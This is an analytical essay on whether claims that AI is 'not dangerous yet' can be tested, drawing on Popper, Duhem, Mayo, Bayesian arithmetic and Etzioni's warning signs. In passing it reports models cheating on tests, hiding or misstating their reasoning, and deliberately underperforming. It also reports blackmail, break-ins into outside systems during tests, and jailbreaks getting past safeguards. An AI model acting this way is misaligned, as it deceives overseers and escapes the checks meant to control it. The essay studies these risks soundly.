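# Testing the claim that AI is not dangerous yet

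## What the claim "not dangerous yet" says

A not-yet claim about AI is a statement that present systems do not pose a given danger but that later ones may. People on all sides of the argument over AI risk make such claims. Sceptics use them to argue that alarm is premature, and companies use them to explain why a new product is fit for release. Researchers who fear a catastrophe use them to distinguish what they expect of future systems from what they think of current ones. It matters whether such a claim is true, since a company may release a model, or a legislature may delay a law, because of it. But "yet" does not specify a date, and it is easy to word the claim so that no event could contradict it.

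The computer scientist Oren Etzioni gave a sceptic's version in 2020, when he argued that several recognisable advances would have to come before anyone need fear a superhuman AI. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". In June METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, could probably not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects at the leading AI companies. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), put the probability that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that he thought the risk from present models was low, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all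 humans'*. He was worried about superintelligence arising from "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, described a rather different mood inside the companies. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to these sources, the models are far more powerful than anything either company has released, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests and so also rewards cheating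 that raises its score. Researchers used to catch much bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of that reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, disputes that staff have these doubts. Her sources are anonymous, however, and "many employees" is imprecise. Two dozen people's accounts of a debate cannot establish what share of the staff is on each side. She also notes that the internal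 models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

The article does not refute Hubinger, at least on its face. He was speaking in September about models that his company had assessed as of July, while the article's sources were speaking in November about that month's strongest internal models and about giving the public access to them. Hubinger had also written in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. Whether two such statements conflict depends on what each covers, and speakers seldom spell that out.

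### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The label applies to different models in 2026 than it did in 2024, so a sentence about "frontier models" can go from true to false even if the models it originally described haven't changed.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, so anyone who denies the danger can say which step fails. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which someone with moderate amounts of time and money, but no relevant expertise, sets out to make a chemical or biological weapon. Ordinarily this person would fail without an expert adviser. In the example, an AI system fills that role, answering questions and diagnosing mistakes along the way, until the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing the weapon. Karnofsky thought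 the AI models of that time were not yet capable enough for this.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The ideal evaluation for Karnofsky's threat model would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see whether they built the weapon. Nobody can responsibly run that test, so testers use easier tasks. If a model answers biology questions worse than a person does without AI, it would be little help to someone trying to build a weapon.

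A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. Users sometimes get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. Karnofsky points out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo the refusal training.

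### The five parts of a complete claim

A not-yet claim is complete when it states:

- which harm it is about;
- which systems it covers, and whether they include internal ones;
- under what conditions people use those systems;
- until when it holds;
- what sign would end it.

Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models is low leaves nearly all of this open. He referred his readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which they can use to fill in most of the gaps.

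The sentences around the remark concern human extinction, but Anthropic assessed a wider class of catastrophes under three headings: misaligned models acting in high-stakes settings, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks have no heading of their own. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack is not catastrophic enough by itself. A hospital worried about its computer network therefore can't take assurance from the "low" rating. The ratings can also change. Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

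Anthropic's assessment of "present models" covered two internal models as well as those on sale. The stronger of the two, Model 2, was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so the claim is bolder than one about released products alone. The assessment had a cut-off of 15 July, about eight weeks after Hubinger wrote and more than four months after Mills's article appeared.

Speakers most often leave out the conditions of use, which can determine whether the claim is true. Anthropic (2026) explains in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic limits access to it. A claim can easily be true of only one of them. The actual conditions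 can also differ from what people think they are. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models got into the real systems of outside parties. The models were running without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet when they were supposed to be in a sealed simulation.

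Hubinger did not say how long the claim would hold. Some risk reports do limit their findings to particular models or dates. Anthropic (2025), in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, set out the conditions under which its findings would carry over to a later model, and concluded that Opus 4.1 met them while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has an assessment window of exactly four weeks. Warnings of danger should also state a time frame, but often don't. On 9 September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) said that nobody was calling AI an imminent high-level threat, but also quoted an Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, as saying that extinction or something similarly bad could come "in the next few years". A day later, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction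 warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It is hard to say whether Christiano contradicted Axios, because neither article gave a date for "imminent" or "very near".

Hubinger's full claim might be that, as of 15 July 2026, no Anthropic model, released or internal, was likely to cause a catastrophe by acting on misaligned aims, automating AI research or helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The claim would assume that the company's monitoring and safeguards worked, and would hold until some specified event. Hubinger did not specify one. He gave a reason for worry, that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought, but did not say what measurement would make him withdraw the word "low". Crossing Anthropic's own threshold for automated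 AI research is an obvious candidate, but it may not be enough to show that the risk is no longer low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and still agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Four readings of "not dangerous"

The claim is still ambiguous after its five parts are filled in. Someone who calls a system not dangerous may mean that it cannot do the harm, that it could but does not tend to, that it could but safeguards prevent it, or only that nobody has recorded any harm so far. Different evidence would support or refute each meaning.

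**It cannot do the harm.** For example, FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for AI research as "CCL not reached", where CCL stands for critical capability level. A single success by anyone under the stated conditions refutes an unqualified "cannot". Failures prove much less, because a model that fails for one tester may succeed with different prompts, further training or better tools. Qualifiers make a claim harder to refute. METR's judgement on Mythos 5 concerned automating projects "fully and reliably", so one finished project would not refute it.

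**"Not dangerous yet" can mean that a model could do harm but does not tend to.** Anthropic makes several numbered claims of this type in its August report, namely that severe misalignment is unlikely in the models, or that little harm would be expected from it. Misalignment here means, roughly, processing inside the model that could affect what it does and that a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to. Observing a model do the harmful thing unasked, often enough to matter, would refute such a claim. The claim should specify how often is enough. In a risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged an undesirable propensity, judged that it did not significantly raise the risk of seriously harmful actions, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". That may well have been right, but a developer who names no rate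 beforehand can keep making the same judgment after a great many bad incidents.

Mowshowitz raises the harder problem that a model might misbehave only in particular contexts, such as when it is confident nobody is testing it or when it stands to gain a lot. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Claims about tendency also leave out misuse, where a person supplies the bad intention. Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 expressly excludes threats that centre on people's deliberate harmful acts.

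**AI could cause harm, but safeguards prevent it.** A working jailbreak, a theft of the weights, or the discovery that a safeguard was off would refute this claim. The last has happened at Anthropic, which first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For those conversations, the claim that the classifiers kept people safe was false for eleven months, even if no contractor asked about a pathogen. In that case, the claim that no harm had occurred would still have been true.

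**Nobody has recorded any harm so far.** One recorded case is enough to refute this, so it is the easiest of the four to test, but it is also the least informative about what comes next. It is still some evidence. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. How much such a record counts depends on how hard people have looked. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic described in September involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed the relevant transcripts. The break-in took place in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict METR's statement, but a list of known incidents would have omitted it for seven months.

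The past record cannot show that AI won't cause extinction, because nobody would be left to record one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's 10% estimate because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one. This is a fair objection to a precise-looking number, but it would be worthless as evidence of safety.

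An invented case may help distinguish the readings. Suppose a company offers a model named Larch, and the harm is writing software that shuts down a regional electricity grid. With the safeguards off, Larch writes software that shuts down a replica of the grid in six of twenty attempts. In two million ordinary sessions, it never writes such software without being asked. The public version has a filter that blocks these requests, but in March a student finds a wording that gets past it. No grid has gone down by April, when the chief executive tells a newspaper that Larch is not dangerous yet.

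If she means that Larch cannot write the software, she is wrong, as the company's own test shows. If she means that the filter prevents it, she was right in February but is wrong now. She is right about what Larch tends to do unasked, and right that no attack has occurred. A newspaper reader cannot tell which of these she meant and will probably assume she meant ability. Comparing the interview with last year's would not help, because she used the same words then about Larch's predecessor, which could not write such software at all.

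## What makes an indicator count as evidence

Larch's chief executive can keep saying "not dangerous yet" about every new model because she has never said what would make her stop. An indicator is supposed to prevent this. It is an observation, named in advance, that should change how likely we think the danger is. Many of the signs people name don't meet this definition, and explaining why takes some philosophy of science and a little arithmetic.

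### Claims that an observation could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his view of science to 1919, when he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper came to think that no human behaviour could count against such a theory. The theory could explain why a man drowns a child by saying he needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and why a man dies saving one by saying he needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation was riskier because it implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, which nobody would otherwise have expected.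 A finding of no shift would have refuted the theory.

Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some conceivable observation would refute it, and that a confirmation counts only if the theory risked failing. Falsifiability comes in degrees, because some theories run more risk than others. It does not determine whether a theory is true. Popper considered Freud's and Adler's theories unfalsifiable, but he thought that both men had seen some things correctly and that much of what they said might one day belong to a testable psychology. On his view, the observations people offer for an unfalsifiable claim do not support it, even if the claim is true.

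A claim that something is not dangerous yet combines a statement about the present with one about the future. A single success would refute "No present model can shut down a power grid", but no number of years without one would refute "Some later model may be able to". The reassuring statement is therefore easier to refute than the warning, because of how they are worded rather than anything specific to AI. Adding a date and dropping the "may" makes the warning refutable. For example, "Some model will be able to shut down a power grid by the end of 2027" is false if no model can by then.

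Vague wording can protect either half from refutation, a tactic Popper called "a typical soothsayer's trick". Reinterpreting the claim or the evidence after the event can also do this. Popper thought that some of Marx's early predictions were testable and turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The chief executive of Larch's maker could likewise respond to the attacks on the replica grid by saying that a real grid has human operators, who would have stepped in.

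### Who or what to blame for a failed prediction

She might be right about the operators. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, held that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. Newton and his successors took light to consist of tiny projectiles, and their system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. His measurement showed that something in the system was wrong, but not whether it was the projectiles or some assumption about how matter attracts and repels them. Duhem thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, extended the point to all knowledge. He argued that we can hold on to any statement if we change enough of our other beliefs, even if that means dismissing what we observe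 as a hallucination. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

People can dispute an AI evaluation whichever way it comes out, because the result depends on assumptions about the test. A test on a replica power grid assumes that the replica resembles a real grid, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that they scored its attempts correctly. If the model fails, someone who believes AI is dangerous can argue that the testers didn't try hard enough. If it succeeds, someone who doesn't can argue that the replica was unrealistic. Either objection may be valid, so the result never forces them to agree.

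Duhem describes a rule for physiologists that would help here. An experimenter who sees a movement his theory did not predict may not attribute it to a secondary cause unless a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. By this rule, Larch's chief executive may blame the missing operators only after she has added operators to the replica and rerun the test. It would help even more if both parties listed their side assumptions before the test, since an excuse nobody thought of until after the result deserves less trust.

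### Severe tests

A claim can be falsifiable and still have faced only weak attempts to falsify it. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018) argues that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if there were any. If the method was practically certain to agree with the claim whether or not it was true, she calls this "bad evidence, no test".

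One of her examples is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around each cluster of holes. Another concerns clinical trials at Duke University, which used a statistical model to choose chemotherapy for more than 100 cancer patients. The model's developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept the ones that fitted it best. When outside researchers applied the same methods but kept the data for building the model separate from the data for checking it, the predictions were no better than chance. A developer runs a test that is about as weak if it gives a model two attempts at a hard task, without the tools that an attacker would use, and then reports that the model "cannot" do it.

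One way to tell whether a test is severe is to check that it detects something known to be there. Mayo describes weighing herself on three scales before and after a trip and finding on all of them that she had gained about four pounds. She could trust the result because every scale had also registered the extra three pounds when she held three copies of her own one-pound book. AI evaluators can similarly run their test on a system that they know has the dangerous ability, perhaps because they trained it for the purpose, and see whether the test detects it. Without such a check, a system may pass only because the test does not work.

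Repeating a test does not correct a flaw in its design. Many studies found that women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease, but a large randomised trial later found that the therapy raised the risk. The women who took it in the earlier studies had been healthier and better educated than those who did not, and every study of that design had the same flaw.

Mayo also distinguishes between a claim being well tested and being probable. Physicists thought the Higgs particle's existence was probable, if not necessary, long before they had tested for it well, around 2012. People who say AI is not dangerous yet often present a probable claim as if it were well tested.

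### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is dangerous after it has passed a test. With the vertical bar read as "given", it is:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

Suppose 10% of models of a certain kind are dangerous, and a test wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe, and 720 of those pass. How much evidence of safety a pass provides then depends on how many of the 100 dangerous models the test catches.

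| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 720 | 6.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 80 | 720 | 10% | 10% |

A test that flags 20% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones is worthless, because its result is unrelated to whether a model is dangerous. A model that was 90% likely to be safe before the test is still 90% likely to be safe after passing it. Yet a company could truthfully say that its model had passed a safety test and was 90% likely to be safe. If the test flagged only 10% of dangerous models and still flagged 20% of safe ones, a pass would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 11%. The test might flag so few dangerous models if they deliberately underperformed.

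An alarm from any of these tests is probably false. Even when the best of them flags a model, there is a two-in-three chance that the model is safe, because far more of the models tested were safe than dangerous.

Further tests help if their errors are independent. If a model passes two such tests, each of which catches 50% of dangerous models, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4%. If the second test is bound to give the same result as the first, the chance stays at 6.5%.

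Nobody has 1,000 frontier models and a list of the dangerous ones. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of the probability of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who found in 1662 that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check Graunt's figure against the parish records. The 10% in the example has no such backing, and a sceptic might start from 1% and a pessimist from 50%. After a pass on the test with the 50% catch rate, they would be at about 0.6% and 38%, still far apart. But both should multiply their odds of danger by the same factor, 0.5 divided by 0.8. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree, before the test, on how much its result should change their odds.

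### Five requirements for an indicator

An indicator counts as evidence of danger only if it is more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it is not, and the greater the difference, the stronger the evidence.

The people who use an indicator also have to name it in advance, or they can choose one afterwards that fits what happened. Someone other than the claimant has to be able to observe it, because a claimant who runs ten tests in private can publish only the most flattering result. Mayo describes an imaginary investment fund that picks several portfolios at random and sends its customers only the one that did best. The indicator must appear early enough for people to act on it. The claim also needs a date or a result at which it lapses, because otherwise people can keep extending it.

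In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, the writer David Wood (2023) asked people which signs we could agree on, in advance, as showing that an AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control. He named these signs after the canaries that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. The answers show how hard the requirements are to meet. Some respondents proposed that an AI would refuse commands, but companies train chatbots to refuse some commands, so refusals are common whether or not there is danger. One named hallucination, in which an AI makes up facts, and concluded that ChatGPT was already out of control. Another proposed "behaviour that cannot be satisfactorily explained", without saying who would judge the explanation. A better answer was severe difficulty in rolling an AI back to an earlier version of its software. Outsiders could watch an attempted rollback, but rollbacks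 also fail for ordinary engineering reasons, and this sign might appear late.

One anonymous respondent had once thought the Turing test was a good canary, but no longer did "given recent progress". (A machine passes this test if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation.) Perhaps the respondent had learned that fluent conversation has little to do with danger, or perhaps machines had begun to approach passing the test and the respondent disliked the implication. We could tell which explanation was right if the respondent had written down beforehand why passing the test would be alarming.

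Wood was considering a later question about which signs should lower people's estimates of the risk. Naming a warning sign partly answers that question, because if the sign's appearance would raise the probability of danger, its absence must lower it, at least a little. For example, a sign might have a 30% chance of appearing within a year if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not. Starting again from a 10% chance of danger, the estimate rises to 40% if the sign appears and falls to about 7.6% if the year ends without it. It is therefore a mistake to be alarmed by the sign but not at all reassured by its absence, or to treat its absence as proof of safety.

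### Three hard cases

Some signs come too late but meet every other requirement. If an AI system killed a million people, everyone could see it, and few would still doubt the danger. To get an earlier warning, we have to look at the steps of a threat model. In Karnofsky's example of a novice who wants to build a biological weapon, testers might check whether an AI can diagnose beginners' laboratory mistakes. That sign is weaker because the AI might pass and the novice might still fail at another step. In general, the earlier a sign comes, the more often it will appear without the catastrophe following. This tradeoff is unavoidable, and if the dangerous abilities all arrived at once, there would be no earlier steps to watch.

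Other dangers have no sharp boundary. In the paradox of the heap, one assumes that adding a grain of sand never turns something that isn't a heap into one, and concludes that there are no heaps. AI developers can reason in the same way if they compare each model only with the one before. Suppose that each release raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous procedure by a tenth of its previous value. No release looks alarming next to its predecessor, but after ten of them the share is 2.6 times what it was. Anthropic's "very low, but higher" verdict on Claude Mythos Preview could be true of many successive models and then become false without anyone noticing when. Developers can avoid this by comparing every model with the same fixed baseline and drawing a line somewhere. The line will be partly arbitrary, but so is a speed limit, which can be justified even if driving slightly faster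 isn't deadly.

A fixed threshold is subject to what economists call Goodhart's law. As *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) puts it, when a measure becomes a target, "it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a company promises to delay any model that answers more than 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. Before the promise, the score was a fair guide to what a model knew. Now every engineer with a launch date has a reason to keep it at 59%. They could do so by training the model to get those questions wrong while leaving it able to help in a laboratory. AI systems also exploit measures themselves. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an AI player gained points by going round in circles.

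Goodhart's law lowers what the table calls the catch rate. A test that caught 90% of dangerous models when nothing depended on the result may catch 20% once a launch does, while the company still quotes 90%. Evaluators can slow the decline by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and using several measures that are hard to satisfy together. Once the results have consequences, evaluators should also recheck the test on systems known to be dangerous, because the earlier check no longer applies.

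### How sure is sure enough

Even a perfect calculation does not settle whether to release a model with a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that such questions arise throughout science. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that their first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked the question in that form at all. Philosophers now call this problem inductive risk.

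In the table, 72 safe models pass the test with the 90% catch rate for every dangerous one that does. If we weigh only expected harm, releasing a model that passes is worthwhile as long as a disaster would be less than 72 times as bad as holding back a safe model for no reason. The ratio, and with it this threshold, drops to about 14 for the test with the 50% catch rate and to 9 for the worthless test. If a disaster would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay, passing the first test would justify release, but passing either of the others would not.

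Rudner considered the objection that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to others. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. But a report need not involve such an acceptance. I can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a further hypothesis about my confidence, and if every report needed such an acceptance, there would be no end to them. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She argues, among other things, that advisers must put their results into a particular form and that a public decision differs from a private one. AI companies'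 risk reports support her case, because someone has to choose between "low" and "very low", and the choice affects what readers do.

A company gains from releasing a model, but if the model is dangerous, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the release. The company should therefore not be the only one to set the standard of proof. A halt can also harm people, such as patients who would have had a treatment sooner, so those who call for one should also say what evidence would change their minds. But a needless delay can be ended, unlike an extinction, so whoever wants to go ahead should bear the heavier burden of proof when the harm would be irreversible.

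### Are warnings of danger falsifiable?

This reasoning is open to abuse, because if high stakes alone were sufficient, anyone could stop any technology by describing a terrible enough disaster. The warning needs some support, and a well-known criticism of AI doomsayers is that their warnings have none.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett and colleagues wrote it on behalf of their AI company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues hold that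 this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" unless it makes predictions about earlier systems. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a murderous superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues add that millions of people use AI every day, in situations that its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly talk is little evidence of friendly motives in a system that developers have trained to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office may be planning to poison everybody. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists some real misbehaviour, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues consider all of this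 behaviour human rather than alien, and so better evidence for a theory of "human drives".

The essay conflates two complaints, that the theory is false and that it is unfalsifiable. If the theory "would most naturally predict" plotting, as its critics say, and nobody finds any, then it made a prediction that failed. That is a reason to think the theory false, but it also shows that the theory is falsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares have reinterpreted their old claims or were always too vague to be wrong. Popper rightly distinguished these cases, because a theory loses support when it fails a test but not when it has never faced one.

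The missing plots may not be a failure. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that no known model could take over or live independently of people, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. S.K. also thinks the best models probably know when someone is testing them. If so, a weak hostile model is about as likely to behave well as a friendly one, and we learn little from good behaviour, as with the test that catches 20%. The cookies are a poor comparison because a poisoner, unlike a weak model, could act today, and we have long experience of colleagues who bring food and turn out to be harmless.

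Anyone who discounts good behaviour because weak models would behave well anyway should say when they expect the behaviour to change. S.K. comes close to this by suggesting that models may not bother to try until they are aware that they can escape or take over. That prediction could turn out to be false, but we would find out dangerously late. Examples of misbehaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour, as a rare sign is stronger evidence than its absence, but only if the rival theory makes misbehaviour less likely. The "human drives" objection denies that it does. S.K. replies that human drives would be small comfort, since humans have committed genocide.

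Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long intermediate stage, powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, during which developers will see problems and fix them. Their evidence is that OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But Yudkowsky also expects patches to work on weak systems. S.K. quotes him as giving the companies a decent chance of managing the problem of chatbots that drive users into psychosis, by techniques that push the weirdness "further from view". Since both sides expect success with weak systems, that success is not evidence for one side over the other. If they disagree only about what happens once an AI can overpower us, the optimists' theory is as untested as the pessimists'.

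Kovarik and colleagues offer a more general explanation for the lack of tests. Unless we are already confident that AI will not cause extinction, they note, we should not test the hypothesis by experiment, and even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. That leaves theory. They take no side on the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", will result in human extinction, and ask what a formal model would need in order to assess one argument for it. The argument is that:

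- we cannot fully specify what we value;
- an AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources;
- people depend on those surroundings;
- a powerful enough AI will find a way round any restriction.

A toy world with one button for "help" and another for "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying values, so we can't learn anything about the argument from it. A useful model must let the AI dismantle almost anything, and must include an outcome that represents extinction and at least one realistic way around the restrictions. If we want rigorous proofs, experts must also be able to work out the AI's best strategy in the model, as they can for some variants of poker. Each condition makes the model more complex, and one that met them all might be too hard to solve, in which case the danger, if it exists, could be "invisible to current scientific methods".

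They may be right, but an explanation of why evidence is missing is not evidence. It gives no more support to a 90% probability of doom than to a 1% one. Their argument also concerns AI of unlimited power, so it does not excuse anyone from making predictions about the systems companies are building now. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, seems sensible in accepting the demand for testable predictions and being wary of high probabilities of doom without dismissing the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares could meet the demand by stating how often they expect models of a given ability to act against their developers' wishes when they have a real opportunity, and by what date. Barnett and colleagues could name a kind of failure that they expect developers will always be able to fix.

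## Warning signs named by sceptics

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published a list of developments that would show superintelligence was getting close. He thought fears of an AI takeover distracted people from problems such as unemployment and privacy. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an October 2020 interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), he said he had grown tired of "speculative back and forth" about dates and wanted something more empirical. He called the developments canaries, and his view was that AI was "a lot closer than we thought" if they happened, but that otherwise the danger was still hypothetical and perhaps centuries off.

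### Etzioni's three premises

His article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, argues that human-level AI is not near and that certain warning signs, which he calls canaries, will appear before it arrives. We will then have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross, he argues. He concludes that until those signs appear, the AI researcher Andrew Ng is right to compare worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

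Etzioni based the first premise mostly on what AI could not yet do. He thought a program as versatile as a five-year-old child was decades away. He had argued the same way in 2014, when he answered Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings partly by pointing out that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test, according to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Aristo, a program from his own institute, passed an eighth-grade test in 2019.

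AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of 80 leading AI researchers to Etzioni's question about when superintelligence would arrive. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Ten years have now passed without superintelligence, as they all predicted. But a risk can be important even if it is distant, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Etzioni had not addressed the argument of the book he was attacking, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

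Etzioni did not count success at games as a canary. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's best Go players, but he called this "a human victory" because people had framed the problem and designed the solution. AlphaZero, a later program, learned world-class Go in a few hours, but he noted that its scope hardly broadened in the following years. His argument is reasonable for Go, but it would also rule out self-driving cars, which are on his list, because engineers frame that problem and design its solution too. If only an AI that framed its own problems could count, just one canary would remain on the list.

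### What happened to the canaries

Conversation is the clearest case. Etzioni rejected the full Turing test as a warning sign because a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He proposed limited versions instead. One used Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers can interpret only if they know something about the world. He told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He wrote that the warning would come when Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic".

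Oren Etzioni's warning sign had already begun to appear. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a post on LessWrong, reprints his article with objections after most paragraphs. A commenter on the post pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score on a set of Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Later in 2019, researchers at Etzioni's own institute reached about 90%. Alexa was a poor indicator of progress. By 2023 anyone could have a substantive dialogue with ChatGPT. Etzioni had also told Stanford that he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and that year OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1410 out of 1600. Although he had also wanted a coherent essay and human-like mistakes, the warning sign as he defined it has now appeared.

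Self-driving cars are harder to judge. Etzioni thought companies should deploy "limited" ones as soon as they reduced accidents, but said they would count as a warning sign only at "human-level driving". By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Over 56.7 million miles, its researchers counted far fewer injury crashes than they would have expected from human drivers. However, the cars kept to areas that Waymo had prepared for, whereas a competent person can drive in a city they have never seen. Etzioni didn't say whether "human-level" referred to safety or to the ability to drive in unfamiliar places.

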